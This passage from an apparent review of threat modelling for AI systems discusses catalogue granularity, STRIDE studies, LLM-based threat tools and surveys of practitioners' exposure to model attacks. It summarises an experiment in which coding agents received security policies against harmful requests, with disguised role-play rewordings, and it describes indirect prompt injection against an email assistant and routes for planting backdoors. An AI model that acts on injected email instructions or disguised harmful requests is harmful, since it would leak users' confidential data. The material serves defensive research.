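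The researchers also did not measure how productive people were with each catalogue. Everyone had two days, and the scores would not show whether one group had reached the same quality in half the time. Studies of STRIDE sessions are a better source on time and missed threats.

Labunets and colleagues also claim support for the hypothesis that recorded knowledge matters more when work is more demanding. Testing this would require an easy task and a hard one, each done with and without a catalogue, but all the participants analysed the same tower.

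Nobody in either experiment analysed an AI system. A catalogue might help more with AI systems, because fewer engineers know about attacks such as membership inference. But it might help less if its entries describe laboratory attacks that are hard to relate to a real product.

### A security policy of fixed length

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, varied coverage much more carefully in an experiment on coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to edit files and run commands. They gave each agent a written security policy of at most 10,000 characters and changed how many classes of threat the policy covered.

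The threats came from RedCode, a benchmark with 27 classes of harmful request, such as reading a password file and sending it to an outside address. A language model wrote two kinds of policy from half of the cases, and the other half were used to test them. One kind listed signs of known attacks, such as particular commands and file paths. The other gave general principles drawn from cases in which an unprotected agent had complied.

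Without a policy, the attacks succeeded about 67% of the time across six language models. The table shows the success rates with each kind of policy.

| Classes covered by one policy | Average space per class | Rules from known attacks | Principles from past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | About 370 characters | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| 6 to 8 | About 1,250 to 1,670 characters | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| 1 | 10,000 characters | 14.5% | 10.1% |

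The narrowest policies gave by far the best protection, but Wu and colleagues tested each one only against attacks from its own class. An operator could use such a policy only if they knew the threat in advance. Broader policies gave some protection against threats they didn't mention. In a test on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the policies covered every class except the one the attacks came from. Those attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% without a policy.

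Policy detail made little difference when the request was to write malware. Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 3.37 without a policy to 0.58 with a single policy covering every class and 0.42 with class-specific policies. Wu and colleagues suggest that general instructions are enough to recognise an openly malicious request, while harmful commands can look like ordinary programming. If the same is true of people, catalogue editors should describe in most detail the attacks that resemble normal use.

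Another reason the broad policies did worse was how the language model condensed the material. For each group of six to eight classes, Wu and colleagues joined the class-specific policies end to end and cut the result to 10,000 characters. Attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against these policies, compared with 36.2% against the language model's condensed versions of the same length. Five of the six models did better with the joined policies, but with so few models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

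Wu and colleagues say that joining the class-specific policies recovers 59% of the gap between the broadest and narrowest policies. But part of that gain comes from covering six to eight classes instead of 27. Joining the texts recovers about 45% of the gap between the condensed group policies and the class-specific ones. It is also unclear why joining them works so well, because if each class-specific policy was close to the length limit, only the first one or two would have fitted before the text was cut off.

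The researchers then reworded the requests to disguise them, for example by asking the agent to play a role in an imaginary scenario. The attack success rate rose from 14.5% to 35.0% with class-specific rules from known attacks, but only from 43.6% to 51.5% with the broadest policy. The advantage of joining the texts almost disappeared (46.6% against 47.1%). Specific rules can depend on wording that an attacker is free to change.

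Wu and colleagues showed the models 731 descriptions of normal programming tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. They did not test whether protected agents could still complete such tasks. Policies based on known attacks caused refusals in 0.11% to 0.14% of cases on average. Policies based on past failures sometimes caused many more, with a rate of 16.3% for one model and one group of threats.

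Low refusal rates don't rule out harm to ordinary work. With the broadest policy based on past failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed. If the policy simply made the model worse at running commands, the model would also get less legitimate work done, and the refusal rate wouldn't show this.

### From software agents to human analysts

In SkillShield, Wu and colleagues varied how many classes shared a fixed amount of text, so a wider scope left less room for each threat. They did not divide the 27 classes more finely or merge them into broader categories, so SkillShield did not test granularity in the sense used for catalogues.

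People face a similar limit when they have two hours for a review. But an engineer can skim a catalogue, skip a category or open a single entry, whereas the agents received the whole policy at every step. Wu and colleagues did not let the agents load a policy only when it seemed relevant, because an attacker might persuade them not to load it, a problem human analysts don't have.

The tasks also differ, because the agents had to recognise harmful requests as they arrived, while a threat analyst has to imagine attacks on a design before anyone attempts them. The experiment also provides no evidence about boredom, fatigue or whether a team will give up halfway through a long list. It would be more relevant to a company that uses a language model for its threat analysis, although that task still differs from refusing requests.

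It does suggest two possibilities to test with people. An editor who condenses ten entries into one might lose the concrete checks that made the entries useful, even when there is space to keep those checks. Readers of very specific entries might overlook a new version of the same attack.

### An experiment that would isolate granularity

A better experiment would start with one set of material and divide it in different ways. Suppose researchers write about 50 attacks on the email assistant, each with a description, an example and suitable controls, and group them under ten parent categories. They could produce four versions:

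| Version | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Short and broad | 10 | A brief description of each parent category with its main controls |
| Full and broad | 10 | All the material on the 50 attacks, as continuous text under the ten categories |
| Full and flat | 50 | The same material, with a separate entry for each attack |
| Full and nested | 50 under 10 parents | The same entries, with a screening question for each parent |

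Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of adding text. The second and third contain the same text, so any difference in results would come from dividing it into separate entries. This would also test whether listing an attack as an example under a broad heading reminds people of it as well as giving it a separate entry does. Comparing the last two would show whether parent categories save time, as the earlier calculation predicts, and how many threats people miss by dismissing a parent category too soon.

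The researchers should recruit both machine-learning engineers and security specialists, and assign people at random within each group. Some people from each group should work without a catalogue, since the air-traffic experiment had no such comparison for its domain experts. Half the copies of each version could include the same 30 conventional threats, such as stolen credentials, to test scope separately from granularity.

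People with 50 labels could appear to find more threats merely by naming them more precisely, so scoring should not depend on the labels. Before the experiment, a separate panel should list the relevant threats as events, such as "a stranger's email makes the assistant forward confidential messages". Analysts would get credit for describing the event in any words, and for choosing a control that would stop it. Someone should remove catalogue labels from the reports before the assessors see them.

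The main result would be the share of serious threats each person found, along with the time taken and the number of irrelevant threats listed. Recording the findings every half-hour would show whether people using a finer catalogue find more in the same time or only after working longer. Researchers should also vary the order of the categories between participants, so that the same ones don't always come last, when people are tired.

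This would take many more people than the air-traffic experiments had. If scores typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average, and a ten-point difference between two versions would matter, an experiment would need about 36 people per version, or 72 for a single comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Finding out whether the effect differs by ten points between engineers and security specialists would take about 290 people. With a limited budget, it would make sense to start by comparing the two full versions that differ only in whether each attack has its own entry.

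## Time, errors and missed threats in observed threat analyses

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on time and missed threats comes from researchers who gave people a system to analyse and checked the results. Most of them measured one method or compared two, with everyone using the same threat categories, so their results are only indirect evidence about how detailed the categories should be.

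### Students using STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured the work of 57 students in the final year of a master's degree in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams to analyse a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. They had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home.

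Each team first drew a data flow diagram, which shows a system's users, programs and data stores and the data that moves between them. It then looked up which STRIDE categories to consider for each element of the diagram. A program needs checking for all six, but a user only for spoofing and repudiation. For each category, the team worked through "threat trees", which divide the category into more specific threats. Finally, it wrote up each threat as a short scenario with ways to prevent it.

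Two researchers judged the reports. They accepted a threat if it matched an entry in the trees, applied to this system and had a realistic description. On average, teams reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7.

*Precision*, the share of reported threats that are correct, was 21.1 / (21.1 + 4.9), or 0.81. *Recall*, the share of real threats that the teams reported, was 21.1 / (21.1 + 38.7), or 0.35, so the teams missed nearly two-thirds of the real threats. Scandariato and colleagues give a recall of 0.36 because they averaged the teams' separate scores.

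One team found 53 of 55 threats, while the weakest found 8 of 60. Without the first team, the average recall drops to 0.29. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers suspected that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. This is an easy mistake to make, because people can't check threats they never thought of.

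In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, using diagrams about three times as large. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, so recall was low both with and without security controls in the system.

### Recall depends on the catalogue

Scandariato and colleagues used the threat trees to determine which threats a team had missed, so a real threat that the trees left out could not count as missed. Their recall figure therefore measures the share of threats in the trees that a team found, which may differ from the share of all real threats it found.

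Recall also depends on granularity. About 60 of the trees' entries applied to the newspaper system. Suppose an editor merged them into 20 groups of three, and a team got credit for a group if it found any threat in it. The same 21 threats could fall in as few as seven groups or in all 20, so recall could range from 0.35 to 1. Scoring against a separate list of events, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would avoid this.

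The study does contain one hint about the effect of finer division. Teams missed the most threats in information disclosure and denial of service, whose trees have as many as 16 and 20 entries at the lowest level. They did not consistently miss any particular threat, and the researchers had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed them. Longer trees leave more to miss, but teams also missed a larger share of the denial of service threats, finding little more than one in four. However, the students may have known less about denial of service, and the study had no comparison group with a shorter tree.

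Teams reported as many incorrect repudiation threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were vague or unrealistic. The researchers attributed this to poor understanding of the category, which a longer or shorter list would not necessarily fix.

### The measured pace

Teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours, about half on finding threats and half on writing them up. They found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour of searching, or 0.9 with the writing time included.

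The earlier calculation assumed three minutes per check. The figure of 33 minutes per correct threat is not directly comparable, because many checks find nothing and because it includes drawing the diagram, which took about half the time, judging by the study's other averages. The remaining quarter of an hour would allow five checks at three minutes each. Nobody counted the students' checks, so three minutes remains a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

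The calculation's bigger omission is the time it takes to write up threats. Students spent nearly half an hour on each threat they reported. If the 420 checks in the earlier example turned up 40 threats, documenting them at that pace would add about 19 hours to the 21 hours of checking. Screening by parent category doesn't reduce this time, which depends on how many threats a team reports, so a shorter write-up format would help more.

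### Skipping lower-priority threats

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at two automotive companies. Teams using STRIDE go through the whole system diagram and rank the threats at the end. Teams using eSTRIDE first decide which assets matter most and why, then follow only those assets through the system and skip the threat categories that don't affect them. For a truck's software update, for example, a team might care much more about tampering than about secrecy, and skip information disclosure.

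At the first company, seven people in two teams analysed a way of updating a truck's software through a mobile app. Most of them had security training or expertise. At the second company, two teams of three security novices analysed a platform for testing self-driving components, and a student observed each team. The researchers judged which threats were correct and how serious they were, and discussed doubtful cases with the companies.

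| | First company, STRIDE | First company, eSTRIDE | Second company, STRIDE | Second company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

Skipping parts of the analysis lost very few important threats. At the first company, the eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team had found, plus four others. At the second, it missed two of the STRIDE team's six but found 11 more. Altogether, the eSTRIDE teams found 23 of the 25 high-priority threats that anyone found, and the STRIDE teams found ten. These figures exclude threats that both teams missed, so they don't measure true recall.

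The eSTRIDE teams did not consistently save time, and they did not find serious threats sooner. They also missed 20 medium-priority threats that the STRIDE teams found, which could matter if several combine into one attack. A team has to set its priorities correctly before it can safely skip anything. When the novices using STRIDE ranked their threats at the end, only 32% of their ratings matched the researchers', compared with 73% for the experienced team.

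Each company had only one team per method, so a good mix of people on one team could explain much of the difference. Some of the researchers had also invented eSTRIDE. The result is still encouraging for teams that want to use a detailed catalogue selectively, but it does not support using a coarser one, because both methods used the same six categories and differed in where and when people applied them.

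### Arguments over terms and feasibility

Tuma and colleagues also recorded what the teams did during the sessions, using transcripts at the first company and notes at the second. They counted 10 to 20% of the activity as "detours", which included chatting, disagreements and discussions of terminology. Every team argued about what the categories meant, especially about how spoofing differs from tampering and repudiation.

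So even six categories can cause arguments if their boundaries are unclear. A team could spend less time arguing by agreeing on a few borderline examples beforehand, or by letting someone file a threat under either category. At the first company, each team had a member whose job was to keep discussions from repeating the same points.

Teams also argued about whether an attack was feasible, and sometimes got stuck estimating its probability. The novices rarely discussed feasibility and found nearly six correct threats an hour, about twice as many as the experienced teams. But a larger share of the experienced teams' threats were serious, and their discussions helped them discard attacks that existing protections would stop. The two companies analysed different systems, so the comparison is loose. Limiting the time for each feasibility discussion might be better than banning these discussions.

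Some of the threats counted as errors reflected disagreements about granularity. Of the novices' 26 incorrect threats, 18 were duplicates. In one example, the novices listed an attacker who sends data from anywhere in the world, and then an attacker who pretends to be an operator. The researchers counted the second as a special case of the first. If duplicates did not count as errors, precision at the second company would rise from 0.77 to 0.87 for STRIDE and from 0.70 to 0.94 for eSTRIDE. A finer catalogue could produce more such pairs, and someone would have to write up, review and merge each one.

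### How organisations run threat modelling

Companies seldom work through a catalogue as thoroughly as the students had to. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations, in fields such as finance, transport and energy, for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). STRIDE was the most common aid, but teams used it loosely and didn't necessarily check every category for every element. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of new threats or when the team had covered the whole diagram.

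Interviewees valued the process more than a detailed result, partly because it taught developers to think about security. Time was a constant problem. Developers lost interest in long sessions, security teams could not support every project, and people had to start sessions by correcting diagrams because the documentation was out of date. One interviewee said that the time STRIDE takes grows exponentially with the number of data flows. In the earlier calculation it grows only in proportion to the number of elements, but a team with hundreds of elements would still need a lot of time.

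Another interviewee had found that teams given worked examples tended to repeat them and overlook other problems. This is one person's experience, but it fits the concern from the coding-agent experiment that very specific entries could lead readers to miss new versions of an attack.

Finding more threats is also of limited use if nobody acts on them. Few of the organisations followed up systematically, and the work often depended on the product manager's priorities. All the interviewees worked in security, so the study reports developers' views only secondhand.

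Tuma and colleagues summarise a 2018 field study by Stevens and colleagues, in which 25 practitioners at New York City Cyber Command learned a technique from military strategy that, like eSTRIDE, considers risk first. The practitioners' results were very accurate, and they still considered threat analysis useful 30 and 120 days later. That is a good sign for training busy staff, although it doesn't show how many threats they missed.

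### Threat lists from language models

A language model doesn't get bored by a long catalogue, so it might remove much of the burden of detail. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules. Both tools analysed two applications deliberately built with security flaws, and an expert checked how many of the known flaws the listed threats covered.

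| | Known flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank, a banking application | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| Total | 70 | 39 | 53 | 65 |

The best result for VulnBank combines two runs in which ThreMoLIA also had project documentation. The fairer comparison is therefore 53 against 39.

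Some of ThreMoLIA's advantage came from its scope. It draws on seven frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLM applications, while Microsoft's tool uses STRIDE. Microsoft's tool missed all ten known flaws in VulnBank's AI customer-support assistant, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations found them all. Without those ten, ThreMoLIA's best total is 55 out of 60 and Microsoft's is 39. Adamov and colleagues did not test ThreMoLIA with fewer or broader categories, so the effect of its catalogues' detail is unknown.

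A tool can also do well on this test just by listing more threats. Adamov and colleagues did not count irrelevant threats, because a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable, but someone still has to read every threat listed. The expert also accepted any threat that described a flaw or the condition that made it exploitable, so one broad threat could cover several flaws.

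Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools. The tools' threats somewhat resembled those that people had documented, but performance was low, especially for threats that required expert knowledge. ThreMoLIA's higher scores may be partly because deliberately vulnerable applications contain more textbook flaws. Models also have trouble with categories that people find confusing. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G networks by STRIDE category, and the best accuracy was 72%.

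### The cost of reviewing the list

Whether such a tool saves time depends on how many minutes people take to review each threat (r) and what share of the threats is valid (p), because the team spends r/p minutes per valid threat. In the STRIDE study, students found and wrote up 1.2 correct threats an hour once they had a diagram, or one every 50 minutes. Suppose a tool lists 300 threats and each takes five minutes to review. The review takes 25 hours, as long as the average student team's whole analysis. If only 30 threats are valid, the team also spends 50 minutes per valid threat, and the tool saves no time. If 100 are valid, the team spends 15 minutes on each.

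Adamov and colleagues measured neither the share of valid threats nor the review time, so their results can't answer the question. The Dutch interviewees were sceptical of the older, rule-based tools for similar reasons. They said interpreting the output required security expertise, and one worried about a tool automatically opening ten thousand tickets. Microsoft's tool also needed a lot of detailed input before it produced anything useful.

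Reviewers can also misjudge threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot in which 41 master's students judged ten real and ten bogus threats. Each student had a diagram, access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both, or neither. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
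|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who used ChatGPT accepted more threats, both real and false. Without a diagram, they made about as many correct judgements as students without ChatGPT, because they missed fewer threats but raised more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the threats are serious and the controls cheap. Students with both ChatGPT and a diagram did little better than chance. Each group had only about ten students, and newer models may give better advice. But every student who used ChatGPT took its first answer, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that.

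On this evidence, LLM assistance shifts at least some of the work of a detailed analysis from searching for threats to reviewing them, and nobody has shown that it reduces the total work. Better descriptions might make the reviewing quicker. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a useful description fits the particular system, identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy and argues why the threat matters. For the email assistant, "indirect prompt injection is possible" would leave the reviewer to work out those details. An engineer could check a more specific description against the design, such as "A stranger's email could make the assistant forward confidential messages, because it can send mail without approval."

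## What surveys say about exposure to attacks on models

A company can set a threat aside fairly quickly if nobody outside the company has the access the attack requires. For example, an attacker who can't send inputs to a model can't steal it by querying it, even if the method works well in a laboratory. The editor of a threat taxonomy might therefore want to know how many real systems a category applies to, and whether its subcategories apply to different systems.

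The most useful data come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with machine learning in industry, mostly in Europe and North America. About half had models in production.

### From access to exposure

Each participant described one project, saying whether third parties could access its training data, parameters and outputs, and estimating how many queries they could send. For each of six well-studied attacks, the researchers then worked out what an attacker needs and counted the projects where third parties had all of it.

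The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, was to let outsiders send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% of respondents gave outsiders no access, and a separate 25.1% left at least one of the relevant questions blank. Among the 203 who answered them all, about 44% allowed queries and showed outputs, and 33% gave no access.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to do | Share of all participants |
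|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, by direct access | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Read the model's parameters and submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Submit inputs, without seeing the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Read the parameters | 4.8% |

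Model stealing and membership inference require much the same access, so their exposure figures are similar. A taxonomy should still list them separately, because a company would handle a stolen model differently from a patient's exposed diagnosis.

One figure in the paper looks wrong. Grosse and colleagues say that 7.4% of participants let outsiders send queries but not see the outputs. That would mean at least 46% of projects accepted queries, but elsewhere they put the total at 39.5%. The numbers fit if these participants instead showed outputs without accepting queries, as a website does when it publishes a model's forecasts. Researchers have rarely studied what an attacker could learn from seeing outputs without sending queries.

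### White-box and black-box evasion

About eight times as many participants met the conditions for black-box evasion as for white-box evasion. A team that reads only "evasion" might picture an attacker who has a copy of the model, and decide that keeping the parameters secret is enough. If the taxonomy listed the two attacks separately, the team would see that secrecy prevents only white-box evasion. It might then defend against black-box evasion by limiting queries or looking for customers who send many slightly different versions of the same input.

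In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed an engineer whose company offered its models through an exposed API, an interface that lets other people's software send queries. The engineer believed that an attacker would have to get deep into the company's servers before using evasion, but anyone able to query the API could probably have tried it.

This is good evidence for including the distinction, but the taxonomy doesn't need two categories for it. The entry for evasion could include a line explaining that the attacker only needs to submit inputs.

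The boundary is also less clear than it looks from the percentages, because an attacker can develop an altered input on one model and then try it on another. In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties, which means they trained them further on their own data. An attacker who found out which public model a company had started from could prepare the attack on that model with full knowledge of its parameters. A company that keeps its parameters secret can therefore rule out white-box access to its own model, but not every attack that uses white-box access to a similar one.

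### Dividing attacks by algorithm

Researchers have published many algorithms for black-box evasion, and a catalogue could list each of them. But if two algorithms need the same access, the same companies are exposed to both, and the same controls will often work against both.

Attack algorithms differ in how many queries they need, and this changes who is exposed. Grosse and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the query counts in 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model stealing.

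| Queries | Participants whose project allowed this many | Evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies mostly allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, while researchers mostly studied attacks that need a number in between. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could fit within the limits of up to 44% of the projects, one that needs 100 would fit about 29%, and one that needs 100,000 would fit about 17%.

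In the entry for black-box evasion or model stealing, an editor could give the approximate number of queries the attack needs instead of adding a subcategory for each algorithm. Readers could compare that number with their own query limit, and the editor would need to revise it only when somebody publishes an attack that needs fewer queries.

However, a team shouldn't delete the threat just because the limit is low. Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on settings that are easy to change. A product manager might raise the limit for an important customer without knowing that the threat analysis depended on it.

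### Three ways to plant a backdoor

The 4.7% figure for backdoors covers only attackers with direct access to the training data. Even that may be too high, because participants said whether outsiders could access the data, and some may have meant that they could read it but not change it.

But an attacker might be able to tamper with data from public sources, such as the internet, before a company collects it. About 42% of the participants who kept their training data closed, or roughly 30% of everyone in the survey, had taken at least 1% of that data from public sources. The survey didn't cover these companies' quality checks, so we don't know how many would have caught the tampering.

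The third route is a model that already contains a backdoor when the company downloads it. The 48.1% of respondents who fine-tuned third-party models are most relevant here, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. These figures measure how often the route exists, not how often a supplier is malicious, so they are not directly comparable with the 4.7%. But given how many companies use third-party models, the belief that outsiders can't reach a company's training data is a poor reason to dismiss backdoors.

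Dividing backdoors by route seems worthwhile because each route needs different defenses, and different people may be responsible for them. A company can protect its own data with access controls, but it needs to check the public data it collects. For a downloaded model, it has to consider the supplier and inspect the model itself.

Editors who take their entries from research papers should also check the papers' assumptions. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues examined assume an attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few survey participants drew a share in that range from public sources, and they tended to use either a large share of public data or very little.

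### How far to trust the percentages

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities for machine-learning engineers. They estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample. Participants who worked on several projects had to choose one, and the questionnaire suggested picking their favourite. The results therefore don't show what share of all deployed models is exposed.

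Missing answers cannot fully explain the difference between white-box and black-box evasion. Even if every participant who left a relevant question blank had been exposed to white-box evasion, the total would rise from 4.1% to at most 29.2%, still below the 34.6% for black-box evasion. Self-selection is harder to allow for, since nobody knows how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered.

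Another problem is that Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees, as people with access through the company, rather than with third parties. The firm that sells image classification over the web might have answered that its model was under access control because only paying customers can use it, even though a customer can also be an attacker. Counting customers as third parties would probably raise the figures for black-box evasion and model stealing more than the figure for white-box evasion, because customers can usually query a model but don't receive its parameters. That would make the distinction between black-box and white-box attacks more useful.

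The survey also measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Somebody who could steal a model might find it cheaper to build one, and a company might be exposed for years without anybody trying to attack it. Incident records are a better source on what attackers have done. But the survey could undercount exposure, because participants could report only the access they knew about and would miss an exposed server that everyone had forgotten.

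### What practitioners worried about

Earlier studies help explain why many companies paid little attention to these attacks. In the oldest, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on models. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

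The interviewees also chose, from a list of 11 attacks, the one that would affect their organisation most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations was supposed to have only one. A bigger problem is that the ranking depends on how finely the list divides the attacks. Model stealing came second with six votes, but if the list had combined model inversion and membership inference into a single entry for exposing training data, that entry would have had seven.

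The five attacks without votes included attacks on the machine-learning supply chain and exploits of software dependencies. A lack of votes is a poor reason to delete them from a catalogue. The list gave the same research paper as its example for both backdoors and supply-chain attacks, so people worried about a tampered model could reasonably have voted for either. Each organisation also had only one vote, so an attack that everyone ranked second would have received none. Physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs, got no votes either, but the interviewees showed some interest in them. The researchers suggest that these attacks ranked low because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones.

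Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online in 2020 and found that 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks they were asked about, which included poisoning and evasion. The researchers briefly explained each attack so that an unfamiliar name wouldn't confuse anyone. The true share of practitioners who don't know of these attacks may well be higher, because only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the survey finished it, and they were probably more interested in security than the rest.

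In the same survey, 65% said that securing models was important or very important. But people who thought it important did not know noticeably more about it (the correlation was 0.07). Experience with machine learning predicted knowledge better, with a correlation of 0.36.

For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and had them draw their systems. Most lacked the understanding needed to secure a model in production. According to Mink and colleagues, who summarise the study, the interviewees considered conventional threats more relevant than attacks on models, and only some mentioned defences specific to models. They also mixed the two kinds of threat together in their thinking.

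This is an argument for a catalogue that covers both kinds and labels them clearly. Kumar and colleagues had similarly proposed adding attacks on models to ATT&CK so that security analysts could see everything in one place, but MITRE put them in ATLAS instead.

### Why they left models undefended

To look more closely at the reasons, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models. Only one had any defences against them, and none monitored their models for such attacks.

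Some interviewees thought security had nothing to do with their work, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Others assumed somebody else was responsible. At some companies, the people working on data collection, model training and security hardly spoke to each other, even though a backdoor can enter through the data and cause damage only once the model is in use. The organisations in the 2020 study also expected popular machine-learning libraries and cloud services to be secure already.

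A more detailed catalogue would not fix most of this. If nobody at a company is responsible for poisoning, dividing it into eight kinds does not make anyone responsible. Naming a responsible person in each entry might help more. Interviewees also mentioned short deadlines, the cost of experts and the loss of accuracy that some defences cause. One pointed out that a less accurate model would cost a bank money.

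Some of the misunderstandings did concern the attacks themselves. One manager, who worked with models that predicted property prices and credit scores, thought the company's security team would stop any attack before it reached the models. But clients could query the models, so a dishonest client might have extracted private data without breaking in. A separate entry for membership inference might have corrected this misunderstanding if it listed ordinary users as possible attackers.

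A short definition might not have been enough, however. Towards the end of each interview, the researchers defined attacks on models and gave several examples. Several people still misunderstood what an attacker needed or which defences would work, until a detailed discussion corrected them. Longer entries on a few attacks might help readers like these more than extra categories would.

Practitioners sometimes had good reason to ignore these attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that they may have worried little because outsiders had little access to their models. That could be true of the quarter of practitioners who allowed no access, though some of them will have used public data or downloaded models.

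Worry is also an unreliable guide to exposure. In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), prior knowledge of attacks was one of the things that influenced how concerned people were about them. In the 2024 paper, such knowledge had no significant correlation with how much access outsiders had. A team that knows a lot about attacks on models may therefore worry more than other teams without being more exposed, so it should check who has access to which parts of its systems.

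### Priorities since 2023

Most of these studies predate the widespread use of AI agents, and more recent publications do little to update them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most researchers study evasion. That matches the 2020 votes, but the claim is based on earlier research, not a new survey, so it doesn't show what people feared in 2025.

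Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. Only one of the six such tests, for a background in privacy, would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The questions about participants' experience covered methods such as decision trees and neural networks, so the survey provides little evidence about priorities for agents.

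Experts' priorities seem to have changed. OWASP's 2026 list puts prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications, and prompt injection was not among the 11 attacks that organisations could choose from in 2020. But the list covers only LLM applications, so it can't show whether a bank with a fraud detector now worries less about poisoning. It also reflects the views of people who work on LLM security, who may see the risks differently from the engineers in these surveys.

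Repeating the 2023 survey with the same questions would miss much of an agent's exposure. For example, the developers of the company's assistant that reads employees' email could truthfully say that outsiders can't query the model, see its outputs or reach its training data. The survey would have counted the assistant among the 25.1% with no access, yet any stranger can put text in front of the model by sending an email. A new survey would need to ask who can write something that the model will read, and what the model can do without a person's approval. The 2023 survey also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

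## What incident records say about conventional and model-specific attacks

Incident records show what attackers did, while surveys can show only which systems an attacker could reach. Knowing what share of recorded attacks used each kind, and what share used both, would help an editor decide how many conventional threats to list beside attacks on models. The public records are too small and selective to give reliable percentages. In the few recent cases with enough detail to check, the two kinds often appear in the same attack, so the shares depend heavily on the counting method.

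### Attackers who don't compute gradients

A gradient describes how small changes to an input would change a model's output. Someone who has the gradient can use it to calculate an altered input that fools the model, and much of the research on evasion uses this method. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rarely use gradients because easier methods work.

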